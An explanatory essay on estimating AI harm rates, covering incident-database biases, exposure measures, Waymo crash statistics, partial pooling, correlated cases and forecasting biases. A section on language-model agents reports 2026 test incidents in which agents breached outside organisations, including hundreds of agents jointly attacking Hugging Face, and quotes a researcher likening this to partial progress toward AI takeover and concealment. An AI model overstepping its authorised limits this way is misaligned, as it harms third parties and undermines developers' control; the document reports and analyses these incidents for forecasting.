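The number of recorded incidents in a year is roughly

exposures × harms per exposure × share of harms that reach the database

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI systems are used more, because each use is more likely to cause harm, or because a larger share of incidents is reported. If recorded incidents rise by 50% while use triples and the share of incidents reported stays the same, each use has become, on average, half as likely to cause a harmful incident.

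According to *TIME* reporter Booth (2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But 2022 is a poor starting point because intake was low that year, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. The trend can also change later because editors keep adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

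Press attention also moves from one kind of AI to another. In a student analysis that was not peer-reviewed, Chen and her co-authors found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent in reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, and after ChatGPT's release attention shifted to language models and deepfakes. Robots presumably continued to injure people after coverage of them declined.

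Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. They warn against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

The OECD offers one possible denominator, the total amount of AI news. Incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of that news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Using a share corrects for the general growth in coverage, but a surge of articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

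### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show what a good harm record requires, though they are not among the four kinds. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The study covered crashes from 2021 to 2024 and measured exposure in miles travelled.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as a crash. American rules had required companies to log even minor scrapes, while human drivers do not report around half of all crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable records, then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each remaining crash. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Comparing every logged crash with police records of human drivers would have made the software look far more dangerous than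 it was.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the rate of about 4 per million for people driving in the same places. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Waymo's former rival Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes, compared with 89 for Waymo when trips with a human supervisor are included. Cruise did not publish its mileage, so nobody can calculate its crash rate or tell from these counts whether it was safer.

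Measuring the rate of severe harm takes much more exposure. Waymo's own analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026) found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. On its safety dashboard, Waymo puts the reduction at 47 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. Two or three more would nearly double Waymo's rate, although it would still be far below the rate for human drivers.

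Even this record applies only to a narrow kind of system. IIHS points out that driver-assistance software, which needs a person ready to take over, has different risks because supervising it is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. A forecaster who combined both kinds under "self-driving" would be averaging crashes of cars that drive without supervision with crashes caused partly by drivers' inattention.

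### Recommender systems

People are exposed to recommender systems more than to any other kind of AI, but the incident record for these systems is perhaps the least informative. If each of the 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps daily saw 100 recommended items a day (an invented figure), a harm that occurred once in a billion recommendations would occur 350 times a day. That would be a serious public health problem despite the seemingly negligible rate per item.

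Most of those 350 harms would never enter a database. An editor can judge whether a car would have hit a cyclist without the AI, but not whether a teenager would have become depressed without years of using several apps. Even a large effect on a population may leave no individual case that an editor can identify. Atherton and McGregor therefore treat a purely statistical harm as an "issue" until someone can trace it to particular events. This rule makes sense for an archive of events, but it excludes the sort of harm recommenders are most likely to cause.

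When such a harm enters a database, a single entry can cover a whole platform. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed Iowa's plan for spending $126 million from a settlement with Meta as one incident. The settlement was over claims that the company's platforms had damaged children's mental health. That entry could represent thousands of affected children, but it counts the same in the total as one deepfake. A settlement also doesn't establish that recommendations caused the damage. Experiments that change what people see, like the study of hostile political posts on X described earlier, are better evidence, though they usually measure small effects over short periods.

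### Autonomous weapons

There are few verified counts of harms from autonomous weapons or of exposures to them. The OECD's monitor had two relevant entries in September 2026. One concerned Russian Gerań drones with AI guidance that struck Ukrainian infrastructure, and the other concerned a Ukrainian sea drone that destroyed an uncrewed Russian vessel in the Black Sea. A language model labelled both systems as acting without human involvement, but it worked from news articles, so its labels are weak evidence that software chose the targets.

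Both entries also describe weapons doing what their operators wanted. Nearly every recorded harm from a car is a failure, but a weapon also causes harm when it works perfectly. MIT found that about half of all reported incidents were intentional, so the problem extends beyond weapons. A forecaster interested in accidents would have to separate strikes on the wrong target from other strikes, but armed forces rarely publish either number.

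Measuring errors per hour of operation or per shot could change which weapon looks safer. An air-defence system may stay switched on for months and fire twice, while an attack drone flies for an hour and always strikes something. If each hits one wrong target, the air-defence system has a much lower error rate per hour and possibly a higher one per shot. The hourly rate matters to an airline flying nearby, and the rate per shot matters to a commander deciding whether to let the system fire.

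### Language models and agents

Incident records for language models depend heavily on what people do with the output. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an invented legal citation is an incident if it appears in a court filing but not if it stays in a private draft. The database therefore records errors that somebody failed to catch, so the number of incidents depends as much on how well people check the output as on the model. Calculating a rate would also require the number of legal drafts written with AI, which nobody publishes.

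A different kind of harm appeared in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, which the companies testing them had not intended. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

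The attack on Hugging Face is one incident if the unit is an event and 700 if the unit is an agent, and 58% of the agents took part. A rate per test would probably be far lower, but calculating it would require knowing how many similar tests OpenAI had run without an intrusion. The agents exchanged messages and influenced one another, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 700, and the 58% is not the chance that an agent working alone would attack someone.

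The OECD's monitor goes further and puts intrusions by both companies' systems into a single entry. That unit is so broad that it hides the most useful fact about the intrusions: two companies with different models had the same kind of failure. One failure might have been due to a single company's mistake, but a second suggests a more general problem. Both companies were testing hacking skills, however, so the result may not apply to an agent that books flights.

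These intrusions are also unusual because they happened during testing. MIT classifies only 2% of reported incidents as occurring before deployment. Companies are often the first to learn of failures in testing, so this part of the record depends on what they choose to disclose.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence has no recorded harms and no exposures, so its harm rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A forecaster who enters the rate as zero treats missing data as evidence of safety.

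Superintelligent AI does not exist, but it still appears in the incident data. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor logged an American proposal to impose severe penalties for developing it, and classified the proposal as a hazard. Such entries can raise a total that pools all kinds of AI.

Some people think the agent intrusions are evidence about superintelligence. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who said the incident METR investigated felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also noted that the agents were not trying hard to hide, and that a later group might conceal what it did. Cotra was judging how many of the steps towards a takeover have now occurred, and converting that into a probability would require knowing how hard the remaining steps are. The incident is still more relevant to superintelligence than anything in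 the crash data, because the agents pursued an objective in ways their developers had not authorised.

### Whether one kind's record applies to another

A harm rate for one kind of AI system applies to another only if the two share both the cause of harm and the measure of exposure. Waymo's rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles can't be applied to a recommender, which doesn't travel, or to a weapon, which is designed to hit its target.

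Evidence about how AI systems fail carries over from one product to another more easily than evidence about how often they fail, especially when the products are built on the same foundation model. It becomes weaker as the model changes. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product may keep its name from 2022 to 2026 while the technology behind it changes substantially, so even one product's history may cover several systems.

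A pooled "AI incident rate" would need a common measure of exposure, such as hours of use. Here are invented figures for two kinds of AI over two years.

| | Hours of use (millions) | Harms | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, year 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Language models, year 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.200 |
| *Both, year 1* | 1,100 | 30 | 0.027 |
| Recommenders, year 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
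| Language models, year 2 | 800 | 80 | 0.100 |
| *Both, year 2* | 1,800 | 85 | 0.047 |

The harm rate halves for each kind, but the pooled rate rises by 73% because people spend more of their time on the riskier kind. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the pooled rate would conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous to use, and might blame the engineers who had halved both rates.

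The pooled figures would still help a regulator decide how many investigators to hire, since 85 harms take more work to investigate than 30, whatever caused them. They would be a poor guide for choosing between two products or forecasting what a new kind of AI will do. A forecaster has to keep the kinds separate and decide how much each kind's record should influence the estimates for the others.

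## How to estimate with more than one unit

A forecaster who keeps a separate harm record for each kind of AI still has to estimate the rate of harm for kinds with short or empty records. Partial pooling estimates each kind's rate from both its own record and the combined records of all the kinds.

### Partial pooling

For a single kind of AI, the estimate is

rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

where x is the number of harms and n is the number of exposures. The numbers a and b are the same for every kind and describe the group. In effect, each kind starts with a imaginary harms in a + b imaginary exposures. A kind with a short record stays close to the group's rate, a/(a + b), while one with a long record ends up close to its own.

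A simple way to find a and b uses the mean of the kinds' rates, m, and their variance, v:

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and a = m(a + b)

Suppose one exposure is one product in use for one year, and a harm is a year in which that product injures someone. (All the figures are invented.)

| Kind | Harms and exposures | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 100 in 1,000 | 10% | 10.1% |
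| Language models | 100 in 500 | 20% | 20.0% |
| Autonomous weapons | 30 in 100 | 30% | 28.7% |
| Household robots | 0 in 5 | 0% | 15.0% |
| Superintelligence | 0 in 0 | undefined | 20.0% |

The three kinds with long records have a mean rate of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, so a + b is 15, a is 3 and b is 12. The estimate for recommenders barely changes, because 15 imaginary exposures are few compared with 1,000 real ones. Household robots have caused no harm in five product-years, but the estimate for them is 15%, which is more sensible than zero after such a short trial.

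Lumping and splitting are the two extremes of this method. If the kinds had almost identical rates, v would be tiny and a + b would be huge, so every kind would get the group's rate. If their rates differed as much as possible, a + b would be close to zero, so each kind would keep its own rate.

With only a few kinds, the amount of pooling is uncertain. If weapons had caused harm in 60 of their 100 product-years, a + b would fall from 15 to 2. The estimate would drop to 8.6% for household robots and rise to 30% for superintelligence, although nobody had learned anything new about either.

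Superintelligence has no recorded cases, so x and n are both zero and the formula reduces to a/(a + b), the group's rate. A careful forecaster would also report the uncertainty. With a at 3 and b at 12, there is a 90% chance that a new kind's rate lies between 6% and 39%. Even that range assumes that a and b are exactly right and that superintelligence is a typical member of the group.

The second assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that before seeing the records, the forecaster has no reason to expect any particular kind to be more harmful than the others. That is reasonable for a new household robot, but people worry about superintelligence because they expect it to be different.

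A baseball example shows both the strength of pooling and this weakness. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict the rest of the season. Pulling every player towards the group's average cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. But it did not improve the prediction for the best hitter, Roberto Clemente. He hit safely in 40% of his first 45 turns and about 35% of the rest. The pooled estimate was about 29%, so it missed by roughly as much as his early average did.

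### Counting related cases

A long list of cases can contain much less evidence than it appears to. Two AI products built on the same foundation model may fail together, for example, so the second failure adds little. The standard correction is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two cases. It is 0 if the outcome of one case is no guide to the outcome of another, and 1 if they always match.

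The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each case has variance σ², the average of n unrelated cases has variance σ²/n. If every pair of cases has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of unrelated cases whose average would be equally uncertain.

Four kinds of AI with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent cases. Dividing AI into a hundred kinds with the same correlation raises this only to 1.66, and no number of kinds can raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.67.

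Even a weak correlation matters when there are many cases. If the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face test had a correlation of only 0.05, they provided about as much information as 20 independent agents. The true correlation was probably much higher because the agents sent each other messages.

The correction also affects the catastrophe rates estimated from past inventions. With a correlation of 0.1, the 91 inventions that Freitas-Groff counted count as only 9.1 independent ones. Using 9.1 instead of 91 in his formula raises the estimated catastrophe rate for one new invention from 0.5% to 5.0%, close to the 4.5% he got by counting categories. Grouping inventions into categories is a crude version of the same correction, because it treats inventions in the same category as perfectly correlated and those in different categories as unrelated.

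The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. To measure it, a forecaster needs outcomes that vary, such as the yearly accident rates of several kinds of AI. None of the inventions caused extinction, so the outcomes here don't vary. A guess of 0.05 would give an estimate of 2.9%, and a guess of 0.2 would give 8.6%.

Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In a paper presented in 1888, Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among some 350 peoples and argued that certain customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of the peoples were independent, since neighbours copy each other's customs and related peoples inherit them from a common source. Ten societies that learned a custom from the same neighbour are closer to one observation than to ten.

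One response was to choose cases that are far apart. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, each representing a different cultural area. A forecaster could likewise keep one technology from each family, but that would discard most of an already short table.

Later researchers borrowed a method from evolutionary biology. They reconstruct a family tree of societies and count how many separate times a custom appeared. This would be harder for technologies, which often combine parts from several branches, so they don't form a tidy tree.

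### Learning which similarities matter

Similarity weights also allow options between lumping and splitting. Gilboa and colleagues point out that their formula gives the average of the whole database if every past case counts as equally similar, and the average of the exact matches if only identical cases count. Between these extremes, the result depends on the attribute weights, which they estimate from past outcomes.

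Argenziano and Gilboa (*Second-Order Induction*, 2018) call this second-order induction, because people learn from past cases and also learn which past cases are worth learning from. A child might judge a car by its colour, but an adult has learned that cars of the same make tend to be similar in quality, while cars of the same colour do not.

In the simplest version, an attribute either counts or doesn't, and two cases are similar only if they match on every attribute that counts. The procedure has four steps.

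1. Choose a set of attributes.
2. Hide one past case and predict its outcome from the other cases that match it on those attributes. If none match, predict 50%.
3. Do the same for every past case and average the squared errors.
4. Repeat for other sets of attributes and keep the set with the smallest error, after adding a small penalty for each attribute used.

Here is an invented table of four past technologies and a new one.

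| Technology | Military? | Expensive? | Disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 0 | 1 | unknown |

Using only the military attribute, the procedure predicts all four past outcomes correctly. The new technology matches R and S on that attribute, so its estimated chance of disaster is 0%. Using only expense, the procedure also predicts all four correctly, but the new technology matches P and Q, so the estimate is 100%. Using both attributes is just as accurate on past cases, but the new technology matches none of them and gets 50% by default. The penalty rules out using both, which leaves a tie between the estimates of 0% and 100%.

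Argenziano and Gilboa prove that we should expect ties like this when there are many attributes and few cases. With many cases and few attributes, different people should arrive at the same predictions. They contrast car theft, for which an insurer has a great many similar records, with revolutions, which are rare and for which historians can always suggest another military, economic or social factor. Forecasting AI from past technologies is much more like forecasting revolutions.

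With enough attributes, one will often fit the past cases by luck. Suppose three of six past technologies caused disasters, and a coder scores all six on 30 attributes by tossing a coin. There is a 61% chance that at least one attribute separates the harmful technologies from the harmless ones perfectly. Thirty attributes also allow more than a billion possible sets, and Argenziano and Gilboa show that finding the best set is computationally hard. Two forecasters with the same table might therefore settle on different sets because neither has found the best one.

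The learned weights also depend on the unit of analysis. In the table above, P and Q could be two branches of one technology, and R and S two branches of another. If the forecaster merges each pair into one row, hiding either row leaves no match, and every prediction is 50%. The perfect score therefore came from predicting each branch from the other branch of the same technology. Anyone who learns weights from technologies should hide all the branches of a technology together, which leaves even fewer cases to learn from.

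### Tests of analogy-based forecasts

Most tests of forecasting by analogy have relied on people to choose the cases. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts recalled their own analogies, and working together did not help them. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes the usual next step, in which a facilitator averages the recalled cases and gives more weight to those most like the target. This is the similarity-weighted base rate, calculated from cases people remember instead of cases in a database.

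The experts who did best had direct experience of their closest analogy. They probably knew more about conflicts to begin with, so the analogies may not fully explain their better results.

In the film study by Lovallo and colleagues, forecasts that weighted cases by similarity were more accurate than regression models, which estimate how much each attribute adds to a film's revenue. This result and their private-equity result suggest that a forecaster should start with many cases and then weight them by similarity.

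In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) object that both sets of experiments depended on a subjective choice of similar cases. People tend to choose the cases that come to mind most easily, which may not be typical. Theising and his colleagues tested an automatic method on 21,808 American firms, with data from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, the method finds past firms with a similar value of one measure, such as profit margin, and uses the spread of their later sales growth as the forecast.

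To compare measures, the researchers checked where each firm's actual growth fell within the range for its reference class. If the classes are good, about a tenth of firms should land in the bottom tenth of their class's range, a tenth in the next, and so on. Past operating margins did particularly well on this test.

The method gives each firm its own set of neighbours instead of sorting all firms into fixed groups. Theising and colleagues point out that a firm at the edge of a group may be closer to members of the next group than to most of its own. The same could be true of a language model trained to recommend videos, which sits between two of the four kinds of AI. A forecaster could give it neighbours from both kinds without deciding which kind it is.

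But a history of past technologies contains far fewer cases than a database with more than 300,000 yearly observations. It is also likely to leave out technologies that failed early. Even in that database, only 48% of the firms remained after ten years, so a ten-year forecast is based on the survivors.

### One prediction and many

Large numbers help with the choice of weights, and they also ease the reference class problem, as Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert explain in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*.

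They illustrate the difficulty of a single prediction with the example of a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people there paid for admission. The crowd includes ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. He is the only person in both smaller groups, so there are no data on others like him.

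Now suppose two models make predictions about thousands of people or products. Both are right on average for every group anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individuals. Roth and Tolbert turn the disagreement itself into a test:

1. Collect all the cases on which the models differ by more than a chosen amount.
2. Divide these into cases where the first model gives the higher number and cases where the second does, and take the larger set.
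3. Compare each model's average prediction for that set with what happened.
4. Correct whichever model is wrong, and repeat until they rarely disagree.

For example, one model might treat AI as a single technology, while another treats each kind of AI separately. For the same 2,000 products, the first model predicts an average 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, and the second predicts 30%. If 27% of the products have an incident, the first model is off by 17 points. Whatever the true share is, at least one model must be off by 10 points or more. Comparing predictions with outcomes in this way tests a unit of analysis directly, and each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall.

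Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to make two reasonably good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. Their formula leaves out constants, so this is only a rough guide. Agreement within 20 points on 80% of cases would take about 265 cases, still far more than the number of technologies in any table discussed here.

The method also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. An insurer could use it for this year's chatbots but would need to check it again for next year's. It can't help with superintelligence, which is in Alfred's position, because even accurate predictions of chatbot incidents don't show which reference class superintelligence belongs to.

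### Averaging over units

When forecasters can't tell from the data which unit is right, they can make a separate forecast using each unit, weight the forecasts, and report the weighted average and the spread. The forecasts have to be about the same event, and each should use units that are as fine for AI as for past technologies.

The example here is the chance of extinction within ten years of the first superintelligence. Three ways of counting superintelligence gave different answers when it was compared with past inventions. The weights below are invented.

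| What superintelligence counts as | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One more invention after 91 harmless ones | 0.5% | 30% |
| A new category after 10 harmless ones | 4.5% | 50% |
| A third case after two comparable dangers | 17% | 20% |

The weighted average is 5.8%. More than half of this comes from the highest estimate, although it has the smallest weight. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the last row to the first lowers the average to 4.2%. Averaging the odds geometrically with the original weights, as Freitas-Groff did for one of his summaries, gives 3.2%.

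Reporting all three estimates tells readers more than reporting only the 5.8% average. The average may not match what anyone believes, much as the average AI matched none of the four kinds. The separate estimates also help readers see which comparison to dispute. Someone who thinks 5.8% is too high can explain why nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the wrong comparison.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as constructed and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. On that view, different units can give different probabilities, none of which is the single true one. The paper notes that Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage considered ranges of probability in 1962, partly to represent a group making a joint decision. A range suits a panel of forecasters who disagree about units, but someone deciding whether to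 buy insurance against a disaster still has to act as if some probabilities were more reasonable than others.

The weak point of averaging is that the weights have to come from judgement, because there haven't been enough superintelligences to learn which unit predicts them best. Equal weights don't avoid this, because the forecast then depends on how many versions of each unit are on the list. The three estimates average 7.3%, but adding two finer ways of counting past inventions, each with an estimate close to zero, would lower the average to about 4.4%.

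### How splitting affects judgement

People also give different probabilities depending on how finely a question divides the possibilities. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. One group gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Other people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. Those three categories cover all natural causes, but the answers add up to 73%.

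Tversky and Koehler explained this with a formula:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Here s is the strength of the evidence people can think of. The phrase "natural causes" brings some illnesses to mind, but naming heart disease and cancer brings up more, so the evidence seems stronger. If the effect were proportionally the same for AI, people who gave AI as a whole a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would give its separate kinds chances that added up to 6.3%.

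Listing parts can lower an estimate instead of raising it. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that this can happen when the named examples are weak or untypical. People might therefore give a lower estimate for harm from "recommender systems, spam filters or any other AI" than for harm from AI.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias in 2005. When people divide 100% among a list of possibilities, their answers tend towards equal shares. They found this across five studies, both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and do not adjust far enough.

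The drift can be written as

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (share of the boxes)

where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares and a box is one option on the list. Suppose an expert's real belief is that the next major AI disaster has a 10% chance of involving an autonomous weapon, and λ is 0.3.

| Options on the form | Stated chance for weapons |
|---|---|
| Weapons; everything else | 22% |
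| Weapons; recommenders; language models; everything else | 14.5% |
| Attack drones; air defence; other weapons; everything else | 29.5% |

The form's designer can double the answer without mentioning any facts about weapons. This bias affects most of the judgements that AI forecasts depend on, including the weights given to different units.

The simplest remedy is to ask the question with more than one list. If the answers differ, the forecaster can show the expert both and ask which one they stand by. The forecaster can also use the two answers to estimate the bias and remove it. In the example, moving from two boxes to four lowers weapons' share of the boxes by 0.25 and the stated chance by 0.075, so λ is 0.075/0.25, or 0.3. Applying this λ to the stated 22% gives the original belief of 10%. This assumes that the pull is equally strong for both lists and that the expert doesn't simply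 repeat an earlier answer. Randomly assigning each expert one list avoids the second problem but requires enough experts for a stable average.

There is little direct evidence on how these biases affect forecasts about AI, but the 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough check. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the group's medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to about half of that. This doesn't look like the pattern for causes of death. But medians need not add up, these three causes are not the only ones, and participants who answered every question could make their own answers consistent. A better test would be to ask a random half of a panel about catastrophe from AI as a whole and the other half about each kind separately.
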